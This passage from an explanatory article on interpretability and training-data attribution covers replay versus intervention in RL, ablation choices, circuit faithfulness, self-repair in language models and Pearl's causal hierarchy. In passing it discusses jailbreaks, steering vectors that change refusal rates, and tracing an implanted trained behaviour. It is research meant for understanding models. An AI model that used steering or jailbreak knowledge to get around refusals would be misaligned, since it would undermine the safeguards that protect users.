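| Left, rewarded | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9820 | 0.9990 |
| Right, rewarded | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.0180 | 0.0226 |
| Right, not rewarded | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Replay compares the last two columns and averages the differences, weighted by the original learner's probabilities. Cancelling the update raises the final p by 0.004, so the round 1 reward appears to have turned the learner slightly away from the better arm. This happens because the update divides by the probability of the arm pulled, so a learner that rarely pulls left reacts more strongly when a left pull is rewarded.

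Under intervention, the altered learner also pulls the left arm half as often in round 2. Its final p averages 0.275, compared with 0.512 for the original learner, so cancelling the update lowers p by 0.237. The round 1 reward nearly doubled the learner's final preference for the better arm, and replay gives this effect the wrong sign.

Rege proved that the signs differ if three conditions hold: the step size in round 2 is above 1, the left arm always gives a reward, and the right arm is almost as good. In his main text, he explains the reversal with an unrewarded first pull, but such a pull would have no effect under this update rule. His proof uses a rewarded first pull, as here. A step size of 2 is extreme, since a single rewarded pull takes p from 0.5 to 0.98.

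### Splitting the effect in two

Let c be a possible continuation, meaning everything that happens after the event. Let P(c) be its chance under the original learner and F(c) the final outcome, and let P₋(c) and F₋(c) be the same quantities for the altered learner. The effect of intervention is then

Σ P(c) × [F₋(c) − F(c)] + Σ [P₋(c) − P(c)] × F₋(c)

The first sum is the expected replay effect, and the second is the effect of the shift in future data. In the bandit they are 0.004 and −0.241, which add up to −0.237.

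Rege states the decomposition for slightly reweighting the event instead of removing it. Giving the round 1 update a little more weight changes the final p at a rate of −0.012 through replay and +0.258 through the shift in data, a total of +0.246. The shift in data matters only if the altered learner would meet different continuations and these lead to different outcomes.

### When logged data are enough

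Replay data cannot in general determine the second sum, because a log records how the environment responded to the original learner and does not necessarily show how it would have responded to a different one. Rege proved that this holds even when we know the original probability of every continuation and the result of replaying the altered learner through each one.

The proof uses a learner whose single weight is 0 after the event and would have been −1 without the update. The environment then returns 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γ × weight)) and 0 otherwise, and the final model equals the returned number. At a weight of 0, the probability is one half for any γ, so the logs don't depend on γ. Replaying the altered learner, whose weight is −1, through a log that contains a 1 always gives 1, so replay finds no effect for any γ. But if the altered learner got new data from the environment,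 it would get a 1 only 12 percent of the time if γ is 2, and 88 percent of the time if γ is −2.

Logged data are enough if the learner affects the future only through its actions. Its situations and rewards may depend on what has happened so far, but not directly on its weights. The analyst must also know the update rule and the probability of each action, and be able to evaluate the final model from the logged distribution. The original learner must also have had some chance of taking any action the altered learner might take.

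The analyst can then reweight each continuation by how much more or less likely the altered learner was to take those actions. The bandit meets these conditions, so continuations with a left pull get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and those with a right pull get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which gives the correct average of 0.275.

Reinforcement learning on a language model seems to fit too, if the prompts and the grader are fixed, because the developer can calculate the probability of every response. It would stop fitting if staff inspected the model and then chose new prompts without recording how. Even with fixed prompts and a fixed grader, the calculation needs the distribution of continuations after the event, and a developer usually has only one continuation. Each continuation's weight is also a product over all later responses, so in a long run a few continuations would dominate the estimate.

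In the two-armed bandit, if p stays away from 0 and 1, the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the step size, while the effects themselves shrink only in proportion to it. But Rege's upper bound on the gap grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. Halving the step size and doubling the number of rounds leaves the bound unchanged, so the theorem offers little reassurance about long training runs. The paper contains no experiments and doesn't establish how large the shift in future data is in practice.

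### Targets of published methods

Rege classifies attribution targets by three choices: what the analyst removes or reweights (the unit), what happens to later data, and what quantity is evaluated at the end. Published methods differ on all three.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the feedback by studying one round of training at a time. It uses PPO, a common algorithm that alternates between collecting a new buffer of rollouts and updating the model on it. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows a record's effect through later rounds, including its effect on the data the model collects. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts for training language models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

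| Target | Unit | Later data | Quantity evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional intervention | One event in one run | New data from the altered learner | Any measure of the final model |
| Hu and colleagues | One record in the current buffer | None, since the target ends with the round | Estimated reward, or the chance of a chosen action, in that round |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in one update | New data from the altered learner | Estimated reward of the final model |
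| Zhu and colleagues | One prompt | Old responses from the starting model stand in for new ones | Reward on a set of validation prompts |

Hu and colleagues scored each record by whether its gradient pointed towards higher estimated reward, and dropped harmful records before each update. On control and navigation tasks, training with this filter matched the performance of ordinary training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. They also trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to produce less toxic text. There, filtering removed about half the data in each round and cut the running time to roughly a quarter.

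Those experiments compare whole training runs, each of which collected its own data, so they give good evidence about the effect of using the filter, with all the feedback included. They don't show what any single record caused, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack "a clear counterfactual interpretation".

Liu and colleagues come closest to estimating the effect of intervention. They extend unrolled differentiation with a term for how a change in the weights alters the chance of collecting each later record. To test it, they removed groups of records on two simulated robot tasks, retrained for two rounds with newly collected data, and correlated the predicted effects with the actual ones. The correlations were 0.055 and 0.138 for TracIn, which ignores how effects carry through later updates, and 0.191 and 0.218 for their method without the new term. Adding the term raised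 the first correlation to 0.192 and left the second at 0.218.

This is some evidence that the shift in future data was small in those tasks, but the test was not demanding. Two rounds leave little time for feedback to build up, and correlations of about 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained. The new term is also incomplete, because in practice it covers how the altered model would act in a given situation but not how its earlier actions would change the situations it reaches. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on data collection may dominate in other settings.

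Following effects over several rounds did matter. In a moon-landing simulation, some records that looked harmful within their own round helped in the long run. Liu and colleagues built a filter on the version without the data-collection term, and on average it needed 42.8 percent fewer rollouts than ordinary training. On the GPT-Neo toxicity task, it was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' filter. Within each window of up to five rounds, the filter retrains on the rollouts it has kept and collects no new ones, so it resembles replay. The experiment therefore can't show how much the shift in future data matters for a language model.

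Zhu and colleagues reuse old responses because generating new ones is slow. For their model with 1.5 billion parameters, generating a batch of responses took about nine times as long as calculating the gradient. When trained on the best tenth of the prompts at each stage, the model reached 69.5 percent average accuracy on the target benchmarks after 500 steps. When trained on all the prompts, it took 1,000 steps to reach 69.4 percent. The old responses are a reasonable substitute for new ones only while the model still behaves much as it did at the start. Safety researchers often want to explain a behaviour that emerges during training, and the old responses may contain no examples of it.

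Other methods for language models are also limited to the current update. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, keep the rollouts whose gradients agree with those of human-preferred solutions. Their exact-match accuracy was 3 to 13 percentage points higher than ordinary PPO's for all 15 pairs of model and benchmark they report. Some of the gain may come from the extra guidance in those solutions. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, compare each rollout with the average gradient of its batch, so they don't need such solutions.

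### Searching for the rollouts that taught a behaviour

Improving training is a different goal from finding out where a behaviour came from. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution methods could trace a behaviour to its source in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Ten supervised examples first taught the model to associate the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The attribution methods had to find the rollouts that received the bonus.

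In an earlier, closely matched set-up, Nautiyal retrained without the rewarded rollouts. The share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. So as a group, the rewarded rollouts caused part of the behaviour, though the experiment does not separate their direct effect from their effect on later rollouts.

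Gradient methods did about as well as a ranking of training steps by gradient size that made no reference to "QZXBT". Between 38 and 42 percent of the rollouts the gradient methods picked were correct, compared with 39 to 42 percent for the size ranking and about 9 percent by chance. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and learns only when their rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, so steps with bonus rollouts tended to have large gradients whatever the model was learning.

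Scoring each rollout separately gave unstable results. The training logs did not contain the original text, so Nautiyal generated new responses from saved models and controlled for how probable each response was. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one model scored 0.624 with one set of responses and 0.526 with another. An auditor with only one set could have concluded either that the score was above chance or that it was close to chance.

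The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone was more consistent, and pointed in the expected direction with all three seeds. Using only those tokens may help trace a behaviour that shows up in a specific word. Nautiyal leaves open whether it would work for a behaviour spread across a whole response, such as flattery.

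## What does removing a component of a model measure?

Researchers often study a component of a trained network by removing it and seeing what changes. Unlike removing a training example, this needs no retraining, because the other weights stay the same. But later layers take the component's output as an input and can't run without a value there. Researchers therefore replace the output with another value, a procedure called ablation, and their choice of value determines the counterfactual.

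In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Each adds its output to a running total, from which the model makes its prediction.

### Five replacement values

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | Its average output over a set of inputs |
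| Resample | Its output on another input, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual-input | Its output on a chosen partner input, such as the same sentence with different names |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage to the model's performance on the task |

Resample and counterfactual-input ablation are forms of activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input.

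Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the model squares that number. The model's normal output is then 1 or 9. We measure the damage from an ablation as the squared difference between the ablated and normal outputs, averaged over inputs.

| Ablation | Replacement | Model returns | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | ½ × (0 − 1)² + ½ × (0 − 9)² = 41 |
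| Mean | 2 | 4 | ½ × (4 − 1)² + ½ × (4 − 9)² = 17 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | ½ × 0² + ½ × 8² = 32 |
| Optimal | √5, about 2.24 | 5 | ½ × (5 − 1)² + ½ × (5 − 9)² = 16 |

In the resample row, half the time the random value matches the original and does no damage. The other half of the time, the model returns 9 instead of 1, or 1 instead of 9. To find the optimal constant, let c be the number the model returns. The loss is ½(c − 1)² + ½(c − 9)², which equals 16 + (c − 5)² and is smallest when c is 5.

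The loss under counterfactual-input ablation depends on the partners. It is 64 if every input's partner has the other value, and 0 if every partner has the same value.

Zero ablation can also give different losses for two models that compute the same function. Suppose a second model has a component that outputs −1 or 1, and its next layer adds 2 before squaring. This model computes the same function as the first, but setting its component to zero makes it return 4, so the loss is 17 instead of 41. Mean, resample and optimal ablation each give the same loss in both models.

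### The argument for optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last method in the table. They begin with a question, as ICH recommends for trials: what is the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component? They measure performance by how closely the ablated model's predictions match the original's. They keep the rest of the model fixed and require that the replacement carry no information about the current input.

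An ablation is total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual-input ablation is only partial, because the replacement comes from a paired input that depends on the original. For example, a paired sentence that changes only the names keeps the original sentence's structure.

Replacing a component's output can harm performance through deletion or spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or may conflict with information from other components and produce a combination that never arose in training.

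All total ablations delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing. In the squaring model the minimum is 16, and spoofing adds 25 under zero ablation, 1 under mean ablation and 16 under resample ablation.

The proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest loss is short. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs the constant a, and let a* be the constant that makes g smallest. Any total ablation uses some replacement A, possibly random, that is independent of the input. Its average loss is therefore the average of g(A), and an average can't be lower than the smallest value:

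E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

In the squaring model, g(1) and g(3) are both 32, so choosing randomly between them also gives 32. The partners with matching values, which gave a loss of 0, show why the proof fails for partial ablations.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt mentions Anna and Tom and ends with "Tom passed the salt to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block separately and measured the loss, which they call the gap.

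| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual-input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual-input | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about nine-tenths of the damage under zero ablation and two-thirds under mean ablation came from the replacement value. These shares may be too low, because Li and Janson searched for the best constants by gradient descent and may not have found the exact minimum. They also acknowledge that some spoofing remains under optimal ablation, because a component that normally carries strong information may have no neutral value.

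### Other questions need other ablations

The proof establishes which ablation answers Li and Janson's question, but not whether researchers should want to know the "best performance". Measuring best performance is like running a drug trial to estimate the outcome if every patient who stopped treatment had received the best available substitute. That is a legitimate estimand, but few patients will receive that substitute. Li and Janson say they have no entirely precise definition of a component's importance.

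| Question | Suitable ablation |
|---|---|
| How well could the model do if this component carried no information about the input? | Optimal |
| What happens if an engineer deletes the component and changes nothing else? | Zero |
| What does the component's variation contribute, if its average output stays in place? | Mean |
| What happens if the component carries information from an unrelated input? | Resample |
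| Which components make the model respond differently to these two inputs? | Counterfactual-input |

Zero ablation is the right choice for someone who plans to delete the component, even though it looked arbitrary in the squaring model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used it for this kind of question. The paper treats a head's output as an average plus a variation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper therefore interprets a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the head when the alternative is removing it completely.

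*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) makes the same distinction for the IOI task. GPT-2 must predict that a name comes next and then choose the right name. A name comes next in every IOI prompt, so mean ablation over these prompts preserves that information. Researchers should use zero ablation to find the components that predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation to study only the choice between names.

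A weakness of optimal ablation is that its constants, which are fitted to keep performance high, may activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. However, experiments on language models have found a good deal of redundancy.

### Circuits that change with the ablation

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to account for its behaviour on a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. The choice of ablation method matters much more in this test than when ablating a single component, because most of the network runs on replacement values.

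The best-known circuit is the one Kevin Wang and four co-authors found for the IOI task in GPT-2. They measured how much higher the circuit's logit was for the right name than for the other name in the prompt. This difference was 87 percent of the intact model's.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways, and some scores were above 100 percent or below zero. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections gave higher scores than ablating whole components, and the version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100 percent.

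Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the intact model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 percent, but averaging the separate percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. The original study divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead.

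Researchers have also examined tiny transformers compiled from a known program instead of trained. One calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head uses the connection from the input only to learn each character's position. Positions are the same in every text, so resample ablation preserves this information and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and the connection looks essential.

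An earlier study compared the results of three automatic search methods with the circuit required under zero ablation, and none of the methods recovered it fully. The methods themselves, however, used or approximated resample ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on connections and compared the results of all three with the circuit required under resample ablation. All three recovered this circuit perfectly, so the apparent failure came from judging the methods against a different estimand from the one they targeted.

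*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with different ablations. The table gives results for one fast search method, edge attribution patching. Each score is the distance between the circuit's performance and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. Randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.72 and 0.75.

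| Task and model | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Counterfactual-input ablation did best each time, but Mueller and colleagues note that this is unsurprising because they also used it to score the circuits. In the one model they had trained to use a known circuit, the search identified the right connections slightly less well with counterfactual inputs (0.73, where 1 is perfect) than with mean ablation (0.78) or optimal ablation (0.77). The comparison is also a weak test of Li and Janson's method, which fits the constants and the circuit together. Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants first to save computation.

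The scores don't show that counterfactual-input ablation is best in general. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For instance, if the partner sentence replaces one name with a random name, the circuit's task is to rank the right name above a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

Two studies show how much a conclusion can depend on the ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one group of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that group than other circuits. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. It disappeared under zero ablation, and in two models it reversed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used counterfactual inputs to find circuits for a task about documenting Python code. When these circuits were tested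 with mean ablation, two had an accuracy of zero and another scored 0.92. The choice of method seemed to matter more when more connections were ablated.

Other conclusions do hold up. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task, using six tasks and five models. In circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6 percent of the components for one example belonged to the task's common circuit. But these circuits were hardly specific, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific but less consistent, with a median overlap of only 3.9 percent.

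Li and Subramani used zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Switching to a second method of searching for circuits made more difference, widening the gap from 0.7 points to 5.4. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 percent of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

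### When later layers compensate

Choosing a replacement value doesn't fully define the estimand, because ablating a component also changes what later components do. The total effect includes those changes, while the direct effect excludes them by holding every other component at its original output.

Suppose one layer adds 10 to the logit of the right answer and a later layer adds 1, for a total of 11. When we set the first layer's output to zero, the later layer adds 8 instead of 1. The direct effect of the ablation is −10, but the total effect is −3.

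In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of ablating layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

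Someone who wants to disable a behaviour by deleting a component needs the total effect, because the later layers will still be there. Finding out what the component contributes to the intact model's answer requires the direct effect, and a small total effect could lead someone to dismiss an important component.

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensate in two ways. Some attention layers contribute more after the ablation. Some late MLP blocks normally push down the model's preferred answer, and push less once an earlier layer stops promoting it. In the example, the later layer could instead subtract 7 before the ablation and nothing after it. The answer's logit would then fall from 3 to 0, again a total effect of −3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced the second kind of compensation to individual neurons in Pythia-160M,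 a small model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is not a reaction to damage at all. In their view, later components respond to the ablated component's signal in the same steady way whether or not anyone intervenes. To test this, they varied the size of the intervention. They paired each true statement with a false one and defined the dose of a replacement value v as

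dose = 2 × (m − v) ÷ Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the component's outputs on the two statements, and Δ is its output on the partner statement minus its output on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the component's output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its outputs on the two statements, and −1 replaces its output with its output on the partner statement.

In the squaring model, this formula shows that zero ablation can strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. For an input with value 1 and a partner with value 3, m is 2 and Δ is 2, so the dose is 2, and setting the component to zero doubles the signal that distinguishes the input from its partner. For an input with value 3 and a partner with value 1, the dose is −2, so zero ablation doubles the signal and reverses it. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 in both cases, but in real models its dose varies from pair to pair.

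In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues identified the one or two neurons that contributed most to the true-or-false answer, then examined 81 later units that these neurons could affect. For 68 of the units, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly with the dose. As the signal weakened, the contribution grew for 52 units and shrank for 16. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others well. A backup that switches on only after damage would have produced a bend in the line.

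This is good evidence that much of the compensation in this task is a gradual response. It is less clear whether the same holds elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at a single word position and chose units whose weights were visibly linked to words about truth. They also tested GPT-2 on the IOI task, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line. A unit whose contribution grows as the signal weakens may have been supporting the answer all along, rather than opposing it beforehand.

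Redundancy can also hide a component's role without any change in later layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, in GPT-2 small. Ablating five heads already known for this ability removed 60.8 percent of the benefit the model gets from repetition. Ablating a group of thirty heads removed 94.7 percent, while ablating random groups removed a median of 1.9 percent. The other heads in the group had almost no effect individually. As with duplicate training examples, components with almost no individual effect can have a large effect as a group.

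### Training without the component

Someone who says that a model "would not have" an ability without a certain component may have another counterfactual in mind, a model trained without the component. Ablation doesn't estimate this, because the remaining components in an ablated model keep the weights they learned alongside the removed one. If the component had been missing throughout training, the others could have learned to do its work.

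Retraining can't replace ablation either if the aim is to understand an existing model. Li and Janson discuss training with dropout, which switches off random components during training so that the model learns to treat zero as "no information". Zero ablation would then involve little spoofing. But dropout also trains the model to spread each task over many components, so the result would describe a different, more redundant model.

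One experiment comes close to training a model without the induction mechanism. In ordinary training, induction heads appear suddenly, around the time models become much better at using earlier text. Some researchers took this as a sign that induction gives rise to in-context learning in general, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every word that induction could have predicted. This removed most of the incentive to learn induction.

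The resulting model was 66 percent less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen words had almost no effect on copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps. On 34 tasks where the model must produce an answer instead of copying it, such as naming a country's capital, the new model averaged 19.5 percent accuracy, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When the researchers also kept the right answer out of the examples in the prompt, the new model averaged 22.1 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for the ordinary model.

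So models can acquire this kind of in-context learning with much weaker induction. Şahin and colleagues changed the training loss but not the architecture, and some weaker induction heads still formed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without any. The main results also come from only one seed per condition. They are consistent with ablation studies in which removing induction heads harms an ordinary model, since that model learned to rely on them.

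Ablation can substitute for retraining if developers design the model for it. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) built image generators out of many separate networks, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged the networks' predictions. They completely removed one image's influence by dropping every network that had trained on it. However, the dropped networks had also learned from other images, so the smaller ensemble differs from one retrained on all the remaining data.

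Dai and Gifford compared ablation with retraining by checking how often the training images with the most influence on a generated image were also among those that looked most like it. They found some overlap for 272 of 1,024 generated images with ablation and 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The similar totals are weak evidence that the methods agree, because the most influential training images could differ between them. In an ordinary language model, all the training texts shape the same weights, so removing components cannot erase the influence of one text alone.

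## What does an intervention inside a model show about its mechanism?

If changing a component's output changes a model's answer, the component affects that answer. Researchers often conclude more, for example that the component "encodes" a concept, or that they have found "the circuit" for a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these stronger claims often need evidence that the experiments did not provide. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to show what is missing.

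### Three kinds of question about refusal

Pearl's levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues explain them with a model that refuses some harmful requests and complies with others.

Association questions concern whether two things are statistically related. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier that uses one layer's activations (its internal values) to predict whether the model will refuse. The probe can succeed only if P(refusal | activations) differs from P(refusal).

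An intervention question is about what happens when someone changes something. The researcher might patch the layer by setting its activations to a value v, or add a steering vector, which shifts the activations in a chosen direction. For the patch, the quantity is the probability of refusal given that change, written P(refusal | do(activations = v)), where "do" means that the researcher set the value instead of observing it.

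A counterfactual question is about one case. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, has worked. A counterfactual question would then be whether the model would have refused if its activations had been different.

| Level | Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Information about refusal can be read from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
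| Intervention | A patch or steering vector changes how often the model refuses | This change alters refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, different activations would have led to a refusal | This change would have prevented this failure | The same change would work on other prompts |

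A probe can read a word's part of speech from the language model BERT with over 97 percent accuracy. But in an experiment that Joshi and colleagues cite, probes also did well at predicting labels that researchers assigned to words at random. High accuracy may therefore partly reflect memorisation by the probe, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Steering has a similar limit. A vector that reliably produces refusals gives the researcher a way to control refusal, but the model's refusals without steering may not depend on that direction. The vector may also change several concepts at once, and other vectors may work just as well.

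### Why different circuits can fit the same evidence

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if switching it on produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. Suppose a model has two internal signals, A and B, which are both on for harmful requests and off for harmless ones. Here are three ways it might decide when to refuse:

| The model refuses when | Switch A on, harmless request | Switch A off, harmful request |
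|---|---|---|
| A is on | Refuses | Complies |
| A or B is on | Refuses | Refuses |
| A and B are both on | Complies | Complies |

In the second model, A is sufficient but not necessary. B would pass the same test, so two research teams could each report a different "refusal circuit" from sound experiments. In the third model, A is necessary but not sufficient.

A researcher who runs only the first test can't tell the first two models apart. They form an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if every explanation in the class gives it the same value. The effect of switching A on is identifiable here, but the effect of deleting A is not, because deletion would disable refusal in one model and do nothing in the other. The per-protocol effect in the invented drug trial was also unidentifiable, because the data were consistent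 with any value from 1 to 41 points.

What researchers can identify about a model depends on what they can do to it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until a magnet reveals the difference.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested how common the problem is, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. In these networks, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

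Language models are too large for a complete list, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a way to test small groups of neurons exhaustively. The interpretability company Goodfire had changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires.

Each question had two steps, such as identifying the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and then naming its capital. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In each test, Yavuz set the neurons in the subset to the values they take when the model answers only the first step, where the right answer is "France". The answer "flipped" if the model then preferred "France" to "Paris".

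| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1 to 6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1 to 8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1 to 7) | 7 of 8 |

Intervening on 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, so the choice of neurons matters. But no flip needed all 12 chosen neurons, and more than half of the flipped questions had at least two separate sets of neurons that were each enough to flip the answer. There may be more such sets, because Yavuz looked only within the 12 chosen neurons. A flip also doesn't show that the neurons carry the answer "France". Inserting values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is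 just disruption.

Removing neurons can have a large effect on a model yet reveal little about what those neurons do. In another experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals barely changed it. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model relied on for all the questions, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

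### Checking what would have happened on one prompt

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims about a single prompt "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too pessimistic about neural networks, though it is true of counterfactual claims about a single patient.

Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain why the third level is so hard in medicine. An average effect requires only the distribution of outcomes with treatment and the distribution without it, and a randomised trial supplies both. A claim about necessity also requires knowing how the two outcomes go together in the same person, which no trial can observe. The probability of necessity is

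P(Y(0) = 0 | treated, Y(1) = 1)

This is the share of treated people with the outcome who would not have had it without the treatment.

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and only 40 after a researcher ablates a component. These totals show only that between 20 and 60 of the original refusals depended on the component. The number is 20 if the ablated model refuses only prompts that the intact model also refused, and 60 if the two models refuse entirely different prompts. Someone running a clinical trial would need further assumptions to narrow the range, but the researcher can run all 100 prompts on both models and count the original refusals that disappear.

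*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual realizable if physical operations can produce samples of it for the same unit. Counterfactuals about a network with known weights and a fixed prompt are usually realizable.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have output if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the hidden factors behind the original run, change the activations, and calculate the result with those factors held fixed. With a fixed prompt and fixed weights, there are no hidden factors to infer. Patching changes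 the activations, and running the remaining layers calculates the result. So if the patched model outputs "Rome", that is what the model would have output with those activations. Joshi and colleagues say that patching carries out only the second step, but they list as an open question when patching and counterfactuals coincide.

The answer is more complicated when the model samples its words at random. Suppose it refuses a prompt with probability 0.6, and a steering vector would raise this to 0.8. If the model complied in one run without the vector, would it have refused in that run with the vector?

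Suppose the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below the refusal probability. The model complied in this run, so the number was at least 0.6. If we keep that number and add the vector, the model refuses if the number is below 0.8, which has a 50 percent chance. If we instead draw a new number after adding the vector, the chance of refusal is 80 percent. Both accounts give average refusal rates of 0.6 without the vector and 0.8 with it, so we can't distinguish them by measuring averages.

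In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logit of every possible next word and pick the word with the highest total. This selects each word with the model's usual probability, but once the noise is fixed, the same model and prompt always produce the same text. Given an existing text, they infer noise that could have produced it, then reuse that noise to generate the text again after an intervention. In tests on GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B, interventions meant to change one thing, such as gender, also altered unrelated continuations. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of noise would give other counterfactuals. A developer who has kept the actual random numbers and the sampling code can reuse those instead of choosing a kind of noise.

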